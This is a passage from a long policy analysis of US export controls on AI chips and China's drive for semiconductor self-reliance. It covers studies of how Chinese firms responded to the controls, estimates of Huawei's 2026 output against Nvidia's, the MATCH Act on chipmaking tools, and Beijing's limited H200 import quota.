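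The example exaggerates the danger of a cutoff because chips already installed keep running when exports stop. A cutoff mainly prevents a company from expanding. If the buyer still gets 50 units of work in the year of the cutoff, the company's threshold rises from 33% to about 57%, and the government's from 25% to about 43%. A company that expects a cutoff may therefore do better to buy as many American chips as it can beforehand. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, reportedly did this before earlier restrictions, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*.

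The Chinese government can also cut off a buyer's supply. After Beijing blocked the RTX Pro 6000D and the H200, a Chinese company planning to build on Nvidia chips had to consider that either Washington or Beijing might stop it from getting them. Even if Washington never changed another rule, Beijing could push companies past their threshold just by making import permission uncertain.

### Did the controls begin the policy?

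China's effort to make its own chips is much older than the controls on AI chips. Tiffert (2023) dates the current phase to 2014, when the State Council issued a guideline that offered the industry tax relief and state investment. It set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which raised about $20 billion. The Made in China 2025 plan followed a year later and aimed for China to make 40% of the chips it needed by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

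China also supported its makers of chipmaking tools before the US imposed broad controls on such tools in October 2022. The Big Fund invested in AMEC, a leading toolmaker, in 2015, and its competitor Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

The restrictions of October 2022 therefore can't have started the policy, and the American measures against the telecommunications companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 can't have either. Economics Observatory's *What's happening in China's semiconductor industry* treats those earlier measures as the turning point that exposed China's dependence. But the United States had restricted some dual-use exports to China long before 2014, so Chinese planners had always worked under some American controls.

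Beijing has also shut out American companies when no export control was involved. Brookings compares the chip bans to China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. In the early 2000s, China refused the two companies licenses for domestic payments and accepted worse service from its own operator, UnionPay, while UnionPay developed. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard got its license only in 2020 and processed its first domestic payment in 2024. Visa was still waiting in June 2026. Washington had never threatened to cut China off from credit cards, so Beijing would probably have protected its chipmakers at some point anyway, at least once they had a usable product.

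### Did the controls speed it up?

The Chinese government put more money into chips after the controls, but its spending was already rising. The second phase of the Big Fund raised about $32 billion in 2019, roughly 60% more than the first, and the third phase was nearly 50% larger than the second. *Semiconductors*, from MERICS, a German research institute that specializes in China, puts the fund's total since 2014 at more than 686 billion yuan. About half of that, 344 billion, came in the third phase.

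These totals don't show how fast the money is spent. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* lists the three phases as 2014 to 2018, 2019 to 2024 and 2025 to 2040. Spread evenly over those years, the first phase comes to about $4 billion a year, the second to more than $5 billion and the third to $3 billion. Investment funds usually spend much of their capital early, so actual annual spending in the third phase is probably higher, but the phase's size alone is weak evidence that spending has sped up. The totals also leave out local subsidies and private investment.

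The purpose of the money changed more clearly. Tom's Hardware says the first phase was meant to build basic manufacturing capacity and the second to create a supply chain for more advanced production. The third is supposed to make that chain fully independent, including every tool in a factory. MERICS expected it to concentrate on AI chips and high-end equipment, the products that Washington had restricted. That focus would make sense if the controls influenced Beijing's priorities.

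In October 2022, the Communist Party's congress received a report calling for "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology". BIS issued its first general rule on AI chips the same month, but the rule is very unlikely to have inspired the report, which would have taken a long time to prepare. Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* concluded that China's efforts were already under way and that the new rules would speed them up. It also recalled that American controls on satellites had led foreign manufacturers to design products without American parts around the turn of the century.

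### Did the controls make companies comply?

Chinese companies had long resisted the government's push to buy domestic products. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that before the controls, Chinese-made chipmaking tools had only 10% to 15% of the home market, despite years of state support, because customers did not want them. The share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. A chip factory loses a great deal of money when a machine performs badly, so managers had little reason to try Chinese tools until the controls limited their access to proven American and Japanese ones.

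Investors responded to American restrictions even earlier. Venture capital had mostly avoided the chip industry, which needs a lot of money up front, until the United States targeted Huawei in 2018 and 2019. More and more companies then "bought into the government's self-reliance drive", according to MERICS. A comparison that starts in October 2022, when the controls on AI chips began, therefore probably understates the effect of US policy.

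Purchases of Chinese AI chips grew quickly after 2022. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from them rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Jordamøn's figure of $7.5 billion for all of 2025, unless Huawei made most of that year's sales in the last quarter. Either figure means strong growth, but demand for AI chips was soaring worldwide, and Huawei would have sold more even without the restrictions. Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *China Is Building a World Without Nvidia*.

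Much of the switch to Chinese AI chips happened under pressure from Beijing. Besides its rule for state-funded data centers and its block on the H200, the government offered energy subsidies of up to 50% to companies that bought domestic chips, which use more electricity for the same work. If these companies had already been switching because they considered American supply unreliable, Beijing would not have needed subsidies and import bans. Jordamøn also takes the smuggling prosecutions of the previous two years as a sign of intense demand for American chips, a demand the government then redirected.

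The evidence on compliance therefore differs between tools and chips. Chinese buyers turned to domestic suppliers when Washington refused to sell a product at all, because they had no better choice. But the Chinese government had to hold many buyers back when Washington was willing to sell, as with the H20 and H200. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), published on the day customs acted against the gaming card, said Beijing was determined to become self-reliant even where the domestic product was still inferior. It added that American controls helped by forcing companies to work with Chinese suppliers.

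American exporters report a similar effect in other products. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) cites an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, in which 82% of companies with delayed export licenses said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want to sell to China. Its survey also covered many kinds of goods, so it can't show how easily a buyer could replace an Nvidia chip.

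### Studies of Chinese innovation

Economists have used earlier American controls to study how Chinese companies respond when they lose a supplier. The most detailed study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a 2007 rule that restricted exports of goods with possible military uses. BIS's draft list contained 77 product categories, but after a review the agency dropped 18 and restricted the other 59. Using data on about 10,400 companies from 2000 to 2013, the study compares Chinese companies that had imported restricted products with those that had imported only the dropped ones, and measures how the difference between the two groups changed after 2007.

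Imports fell sharply. Relative to the comparison group, affected companies bought 89.5% less of the restricted goods from the United States. Their imports of the same goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The companies then did more research of their own:

- Research and development spending rose by 49.1%.
- Patent applications rose by 41.3%, and those related to the restricted products by 65.1%.
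- The number of inventors named on patent applications rose by 30.4%.

Private companies accounted for most of the increase, which suggests that losing a supplier can change what companies do without an order from Beijing. The sample contained too few state-owned companies to say much about them.

Liu and colleagues found an even larger effect among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, whose related patent applications rose by 361%. But these suppliers had filed very few before. The increase was 0.07 applications per company per year, which implies a rise from about one application a year for every fifty suppliers to one for every eleven. The researchers also had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices from 2014, seven years after the rule, so some of those companies may have become suppliers because of it.

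The main result holds up fairly well, with some weak points. When the researchers matched each affected company with a very similar one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant, but the rise in research spending did not. Patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also increased, which makes it less likely that companies were just copying foreign inventions. The affected companies' sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison group. The study does not settle whether the extra research led to lasting gains in productivity.

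The comparison with the 2007 rule is also limited because that rule covered a broad range of industrial goods, and the United States did not try at the same time to deny China the machines to make them. A company that loses access to an ordinary electrical component can often design a substitute and have it made nearby, but a substitute for an Nvidia chip has to be made in an advanced factory.

CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes a study of dual-use controls between 2007 and 2019 that found Chinese companies produced "more high-quality innovations". But *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that after Washington imposed technology restrictions, American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the affected fields compared with unaffected ones, a sign that less American technology was entering the country. Chinese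 companies also filed fewer patents abroad, possibly because the shrinking American market gave them less reason to innovate for it. Controls can encourage research in China while cutting Chinese researchers off from foreign technology and customers.

### Studies of supplier choice

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the main study of whom Chinese companies buy from. It examines what happened after BIS put Chinese companies on the Entity List and two similar lists. Using a commercial database of business relationships, it matches 92 of these companies with 357 American suppliers and follows changes from three years before a listing to three years after.

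The listed companies lost American suppliers and formed more new relationships with Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, which suggests they replaced many of the suppliers they had lost. The database does not show whether the new suppliers' products were as good. Non-American companies that already supplied the listed firms also earned more revenue afterward. The researchers give the example of ASML, which sold equipment to large Chinese companies for years until the Dutch government restricted exports.

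American suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50% to 75% more of those relationships than comparable American exporters did, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared other Chinese buyers would pass restricted goods on, or that new controls would follow. This is some of the best evidence for the argument about unreliable supply, since it shows that the risk of losing an American supplier extended far beyond the companies Washington had named. It also means many Chinese companies changed suppliers because their American suppliers had left, not because they had decided to avoid American products.

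Investors apparently expected the same shift of orders to China. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* looked at share prices from ten days before an Entity List announcement to ten days after. Relative to the returns predicted from the overall market, Chinese suppliers of the newly listed companies gained 3.48% and American suppliers lost 2.93%. These price changes don't prove that the Chinese suppliers could fill the orders.

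### Demand for Chinese chips and the capacity to make them

Defenders of the controls accept much of this history but dispute its implications. Buyers can switch to Chinese chips only if someone can make them, and the United States has restricted the tools for making them as well as the sale of American chips. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* called the October 2022 controls "a powerful brake" on China's ambition to become self-sufficient in leading-edge chips, even though China was adding a lot of capacity for older kinds.

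The worked example assumed that the company could buy as many Chinese chips as it liked. If it can't get any, it can't do the work without the American chip. The American chip is then the better choice unless the yearly chance of a cutoff exceeds five in six. With no Chinese chips, the government also gets no learning. Distrust of Washington would matter very little in that case. Real shortages are less extreme, and how far Chinese manufacturers can reduce them is a separate question.

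Some defenders of the controls also doubt that they speed up Chinese progress overall. CSIS cites a September 2024 review by the research firm Bernstein and concludes that China advanced most in sectors with no export controls. That is a reason not to credit every Chinese success to American pressure. But Washington restricts the most advanced technologies, which are also the hardest to master, so progress there would probably be slower even without controls.

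After the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales, Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, said that China had ambitions to become self-reliant but that the United States had "just handed China the key to unlock their biggest constraint in the AI race", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Like her, defenders of the controls argue that if Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does, selling it chips won't make it stop. Yang (2025) used the same premise to argue for a total ban. Perry World House observed that China was following two tracks, building its own chips while its companies sought American ones, and that looser controls made both easier.

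That reply weakens Jordamøn's argument but does not refute it. Beijing can still carry out a fixed policy faster or slower, and the evidence on chipmaking tools suggests that controls brought Chinese manufacturers customers that subsidies had failed to win them. Those customers can help a manufacturer improve its products over several years. Meanwhile, buyers have to make do with fewer or worse chips.

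Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, shows how much the American lead in computing power depends on Chinese chip production. It estimates that if Washington strictly enforced its controls, including those on smuggling and remote access, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2030 with slow growth in Chinese chip production, but only 5 times as much with fast growth. Both scenarios assume that Beijing continues to push for self-reliance.

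Events in November 2026 supported both sides. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that new American rules on chips and overseas data centers were pushing Chinese companies toward domestic alternatives, as the critics would predict. But Tencent and Alibaba also warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, which they could have avoided if enough good Chinese chips had been for sale.

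## Can Chinese chipmakers replace Nvidia?

Chinese chipmakers could not replace Nvidia in 2026, mainly because they could not make enough chips. Huawei designs processors that Chinese companies can use for much of their AI work, but its 2026 output was probably between 1% and 9% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. This shortage helps explain why Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays in November instead of ordering more from Huawei.

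The scarcest input limits how many AI chips a company can make. A factory prints circuits on silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dies, small rectangles that each hold one processor. Another plant joins the working dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single package. A company with a million working dies but enough memory for 300,000 chips can finish only 300,000. Buyers still have to make their software run well on the finished chips.

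### Lithography and yield

Chip factories print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a wafer, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, therefore uses older machines whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers. To print finer details than this light can produce in one pass, SMIC divides a layer's pattern into several parts and prints them one after another. Each pass takes machine time and must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometers, so the factory finishes fewer wafers and ruins more of the chips on them.

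With this method, SMIC has reached the 7-nanometer generation, which TSMC was already using for Nvidia's A100 in 2020. No other contract manufacturer in China can make such chips, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. SMIC ran at 93.7% of its overall capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so it had little room for more work. In July, 15 Chinese chip designers were competing for its 7-nanometer production, Liang and Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. Huawei's phones also need more than 50 million chips of this generation a year.

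Yield is the share of dies that work. Suppose a wafer holds 80 large dies, 30% of them work, and 75% of those survive packaging. The wafer then produces 80 × 0.30 × 0.75 = 18 usable processors. If only 10% work and half of those survive packaging, it produces 4. Making 750,000 single-die chips would take about 42,000 wafers in the first case and 188,000 in the second.

SMIC does not publish its 7-nanometer yields, so nobody outside the company knows which case is closer to the truth. Both pairs of percentages come from Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden. He called the higher pair generous in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk interview from the autumn of 2025.

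Huawei's past output is a poor guide to SMIC's yields, because SMIC did not make all of the dies. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of US controls. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so that stock would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips, but nobody outside Huawei knows how much of it is left.

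### Memory and packaging

Memory has probably limited Huawei's chip production more than processor dies have. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Washington had restricted exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024.

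China's best hope of replacing foreign HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary working memory. It planned to start limited production of HBM3E, an advanced generation, by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Two people familiar with the plans said only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with around 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT has to make roughly 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips for the same usable output. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in tests.

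Accounts of CXMT's progress differ slightly. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, which broke the story, said the company had already begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers but had not yet started production. Both accounts could describe a pilot line. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume. Huawei was nevertheless shipping chips with HBM under its own name, without saying who had made it.

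Packaging failures add to the cost of earlier losses because they can waste good parts along with bad ones. At this stage, the plant places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Because memory is scarce in China, each failed package costs a Chinese company more than it would cost Nvidia. Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers were buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. It had reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%.

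### Software

Better software can improve a chip after it leaves the factory, so weak software is an easier obstacle to reduce than a shortage of dies or memory. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported that Huawei's software had 5,270 monthly active developers in September. That is a small community for a company trying to replace CUDA, the Nvidia platform that most AI developers write programs for.

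On paper, the Ascend 910C has about 81% of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, but researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that it delivered only 60% in use, according to McGuire. Immature software is one likely reason for the gap, and unreliable hardware could also contribute.

### The forecasts for 2026

Figures in Jordamøn's May article suggest a rapid rise in Chinese production. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips by the end of the year and expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometer capacity in 2026 and was testing 5-nanometer production, both without EUV machines.

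The figure of 750,000 chips remains a target. Perry World House cited it in June as a reported number, and Huawei does not appear to have published a count by early December. At its annual conference in September, the company said it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems of linked AI chips, to over 370 customers, but did not say how many chips each contained. If all of them were the 384-chip version that Huawei has promoted most, they would contain about 384,000 chips, including chips made before 2026. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), the company also admitted at the conference that supply could not keep up with demand.

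Even if Huawei's revenue reached $12 billion, it would be a poor measure of the number of chips, because a price increase of 20% to 50% can account for much of a 60% rise in revenue. The $12 billion forecast also looks low compared with Futurum Group's estimate for the last quarter of 2025, which would come to about $19 billion over a full year.

SMIC's results do not show whether it doubled its 7-nanometer capacity. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, up 6.1% from the second, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said that orders for AI-related chips, including power, specialty memory and controller chips, had grown faster than expected. These parts support AI processors but generally use older manufacturing technology, so SMIC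 can profit from the AI boom without making many more processors.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

The computing power a company produces in a year is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the US export rules, allows a rough comparison between chips. According to Huawei's published specifications, the Ascend 950PR has a TPP of about 8,000 and the older 910C about 12,800.

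The low estimate assumes that Huawei makes 750,000 Ascend 950PRs and no other chips. At 8,000 TPP each, they total 6 billion. For Nvidia, it uses McGuire's assumption of 6.75 million chips, 80% from the current generation and 20% from the next. It counts current-generation chips at 60,000 TPP each, the figure for the best Blackwell chips, and next-generation chips at 133,000, based on Nvidia's 2025 plans for its Rubin generation. Nvidia's total is about 504 billion.

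The high estimate uses assumptions that favor Huawei. It uses McGuire's most aggressive production scenario, two million chips split equally between the 910C and the 950. It also uses the B200's TPP of only 36,000 for every Nvidia chip, which leaves out Nvidia's newer products.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips made in 2026 | 750,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Average TPP per Huawei chip | 8,000 | 10,400 |
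| Huawei's total TPP | 6 billion | 20.8 billion |
| Nvidia chips made in 2026 | 6,750,000 | 6,750,000 |
| Average TPP per Nvidia chip | about 74,600 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia's total TPP | about 504 billion | 243 billion |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's total | 1.2% | 8.6% |

The true figure is probably closer to the low estimate. McGuire got his two million by doubling a forecast based on the highest public estimates, and nothing published since suggests that Huawei came near two million. Combining his two million Huawei chips with the low estimate's stronger Nvidia chips gives Huawei a 4% share, the same as in his calculation. Perry World House estimated that the 750,000 chips provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors produce. That is consistent with the low estimate, because those competitors include Google and AMD as well as Nvidia.

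TPP measures arithmetic speed, but memory bandwidth often matters more for inference. Huawei announced 1,600 gigabytes per second for the 950PR, and the 910C has about 3,200, compared with 8,000 for a B200. If every Nvidia chip had the B200's bandwidth, Huawei's share would be about 2% in the low case and 9% in the high case, so the result does not depend much on which measure is used.

Including other Chinese companies changes little. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, and its best chip has about 80% of the A100's performance. That would add 1.2 billion units of TPP, a fifth of Huawei's low estimate. But Nvidia sells worldwide, while Huawei sells mostly in China. If half of Nvidia's chips went to American users, Huawei's output would equal about 2% to 17% of the new Nvidia computing power in the United States.

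### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips. The Huawei system has a combined TPP of 4.9 million, compared with 2.6 million for Nvidia's if it uses B200s. Huawei therefore gets almost twice the computing power from more than five times as many chips.

Adding chips also increases the number of partial results they must exchange, so each added chip helps less unless the links between them are fast. Huawei has developed 11 chips around its own linking technology, UnifiedBus, and says its largest systems can connect up to a million processors, according to AsiaOne. A million-processor system would use more chips than Huawei's entire 2026 production target for the 950PR.

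This approach uses much more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about four times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip system. It has almost twice the computing power, so it uses roughly twice as much electricity per calculation. A country with plenty of cheap electricity can accept that more easily.

Using more chips also makes a system less reliable. If, for illustration, each chip failed on average once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a system with 72 chips would have a failure about every 29 days, and one with 384 about every five days. With 8,192 chips, the number in Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD, there would be a failure about every six hours. A single failure can stop a training run because the other chips have to wait for the missing result. Engineers limit the damage by saving progress regularly and keeping spare chips ready, but both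 use up computing power. This example assumes that all chips are equally reliable, so it probably understates Huawei's disadvantage, since McGuire describes its chips as substantially less reliable than Nvidia's.

Linking chips also doesn't ease the shortage. In McGuire's aggressive scenario, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by the end of 2027. Nvidia could build almost 300,000 of its 72-chip systems over the same period. He told ChinaTalk that American officials had always assumed China could combine its chips without losing performance, and that the number of systems it could make was what mattered.

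### McGuire's assessment and the case against it

McGuire concludes that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and is falling further behind. In late 2025 he estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected them to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. As long as SMIC remains at 7 nanometers, Huawei cannot fit many more transistors into the same area, while Nvidia can use TSMC's newer processes. McGuire estimated that even if Huawei made 100 times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

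McGuire calculated that Huawei would have to make about 200 million of its own chips to match Nvidia in 2027. At the more generous yields, that would take 11 million wafers. TSMC makes about 17 million a year for all its customers. The 11 million seems to cover only the Ascend chips. If so, the factories would need to process about 22 million wafers, because McGuire assumed that half of SMIC's 7-nanometer production would go to phones and other products.

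TPP makes Huawei's Ascend 950 look worse than it is. In Huawei's plans, the chip has a TPP of 8,000, lower than the 910C's, which McGuire took as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. But the 910C has two dies, each contributing 6,400. If the 950 has only one, as McGuire thought possible, performance per die rose by a quarter. The 950 also directly supports 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, which speed up inference, and the 910C does not.

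Some of his other expectations are already out of date. At a December 2025 briefing, recorded in CFR's *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, he said Huawei would not really have a chip as capable as the H200 in use until 2028. Huawei has since moved the training version of that chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. The inference version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that its 4-bit performance would be double what observers had expected. These are still only announcements, and Huawei may not produce the chips in large numbers even if it launches them early.

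The best argument against McGuire is that China can stop depending on Nvidia without matching its output. China only needs enough chips for its most important work, and companies can adapt their models, networks and software to what Huawei supplies. Tech Policy Press describes a Chinese industry already designing products specifically for domestic chips, which would make each chip more useful than a comparison of specifications suggests. The Chinese government will also keep paying for progress that would not be profitable for a private company. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he is leading more than 2,000 companies toward over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, and it advises taking the goal seriously.

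This argument is persuasive about where Chinese industry is heading but weaker about the next few years. Adapting software could perhaps double the useful work a company gets from each chip, but the gap in total output is at least tenfold. Demand is also rising. McGuire notes that the computing power used in leading training runs had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, much faster than he expected Huawei's production to grow. He would be wrong about the longer term if SMIC made 5-nanometer chips in volume or CXMT brought its yields close to SK Hynix's, but neither had happened by early December.

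### DeepSeek V4 on Huawei chips

DeepSeek's V4 model is the most commonly cited example of a leading Chinese AI system running on Chinese hardware, and the available accounts support this for inference. Jordamøn wrote that Huawei's Ascend 950PR "supports DeepSeek V4's inference workload", but did not say which chips DeepSeek had used to train the model.

The evidence on training is thin and contradictory. Perry World House wrote in June that DeepSeek trains its models on American hardware, but did not name V4. A reader commenting on the newsletter ChinaTalk claimed, citing a leak, that DeepSeek was training V4 entirely without CUDA. That comment is unverified and does not establish that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips.

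Chinese companies can train some models with Chinese chips and software. Perry World House reports that the startup Zhipu AI released a model trained this way. Training the largest models is harder because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. Inference is easier because a company can divide its users among many smaller systems and keep serving most of them when one fails.

Even if DeepSeek used Huawei's chips only for inference, they would help it train new models by freeing up its Nvidia chips. But according to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 paper.

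### Controls on chipmaking tools

Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, argues in its *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* that if production is China's main obstacle, the supply of chipmaking tools could matter more than whether Nvidia can sell there. China's computing power depends on how many chips it can buy and how many it can make, and the Trump administration can influence both. Schneider complains that Washington has argued endlessly about sales but done almost nothing about tools. He writes that without foreign equipment, Chinese chip and memory makers could not produce even the small amounts they do now.

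Tools are also easier to control than chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that manufacturers make few of them, and that they are heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain. A box of processors is much easier to smuggle. Buyers also need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, so a government can make a machine less useful after the sale by blocking these.

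Some opponents of broad chip controls agree with Schneider about chipmaking tools. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that chip restrictions were speeding up China's progress, but it praised the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced tools. It considered this far more effective at slowing China than blanket limits on chip exports, though it expected Chinese companies to get around some of the barriers over time.

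Huawei's history shows how much access to foreign factories mattered. Its first Ascend 910, made by TSMC, had better specifications than Nvidia's leading chip at the time. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, McGuire told ChinaTalk. Huawei could still design good chips, but it could no longer get them made at the same quality. Export controls on chipmaking tools then made it harder for SMIC to take TSMC's place.

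Schneider goes too far, however, when he suggests that chip exports may be a distraction. Large sales could quickly exceed Huawei's output. If the ten or so Chinese companies that Washington had cleared by May 2026 all bought their maximum number of H200s, they would get 750,000 chips with a combined TPP of about 12 billion, twice the low estimate for Huawei's 2026 output. Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly because factories keep using the machines they already have. These controls also give Chinese toolmakers new customers, which could make the controls less effective later.

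Beijing might also retaliate. The administration dropped a rule extending controls to the affiliates of listed companies after Beijing escalated its restrictions on rare earths, metals used in many high-tech products. Schneider thinks legislation could make retaliation less likely, because the president could tell Xi Jinping that Congress had left him no choice. That assumes Beijing would see no point in pressuring a president who could not change the law. But Beijing might still retaliate to discourage Congress from passing more laws, or put pressure on the Netherlands and Japan.

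### The MATCH Act

The bipartisan Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would put much of Schneider's argument into law. Existing US rules often depend on which Chinese company or factory is buying a tool, but the bill would apply its restrictions to all of China. It would also restrict servicing of machines that Chinese factories already own.

The bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allied countries had adopted comparable limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment.

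IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act would stop ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, which would put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk. The servicing ban could hurt SMIC more than the sales ban. SMIC can keep using the lithography machines it already has, but every fault that its own engineers cannot repair would reduce production.

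In July, members of Congress moved to put the MATCH Act and two other measures on exports to China into the annual defense authorization bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress passes this bill every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law than one that needs its own vote.

The Dutch government tried to get the act removed. On 26 November Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade, told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it". He said the link to the defense bill had made the act much more likely to be adopted soon, and he planned to seek support from other European trade ministers. The next day, ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to urge the European Commission to reject the bill's reach beyond American borders.

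In early December the Dutch parliament wrote directly to Congress, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological advantage Washington wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The MATCH Act was still a proposal then. If it became law at the end of December, the 150 days would run until late May 2027.

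## Why did Beijing let some Nvidia chips in after May 2026?

Beijing let in a small number of Nvidia's H200 chips in the summer of 2026, most likely because its leading AI companies needed them to train models and Huawei could not supply enough good substitutes. It kept the number low to protect Chinese chipmakers. By late October, Nvidia had sold China perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 H200s under US licenses. Many more were in storage in Hong Kong. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

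### The July quota

On 8 July The Information reported that China planned to let its largest AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy a limited number of H200s. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) sets out the terms. Imports could total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year. The companies could use the chips only for training and had to run inference on Chinese processors. They could also process only public data on the chips, not sensitive data such as information about Chinese customers.

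The restrictions on use and on data are consistent with each other. Developers train language models largely on public text, so they lose little by keeping customer data off the chips during training. During inference, however, the chips process whatever users type. Officials who feared backdoors in American chips could therefore accept the chips more easily in a training cluster than in a service with millions of users.

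Beijing would find these terms hard to enforce. Companies could use the H200s for inference anyway, or move their older Nvidia chips to it.

### Deliveries, sales and a halt

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (The Next Web, *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*). In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks and that a few other companies could soon get similar amounts. Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers they could order H200 products again. Each purchase still needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency (Goel, 2026, *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*).

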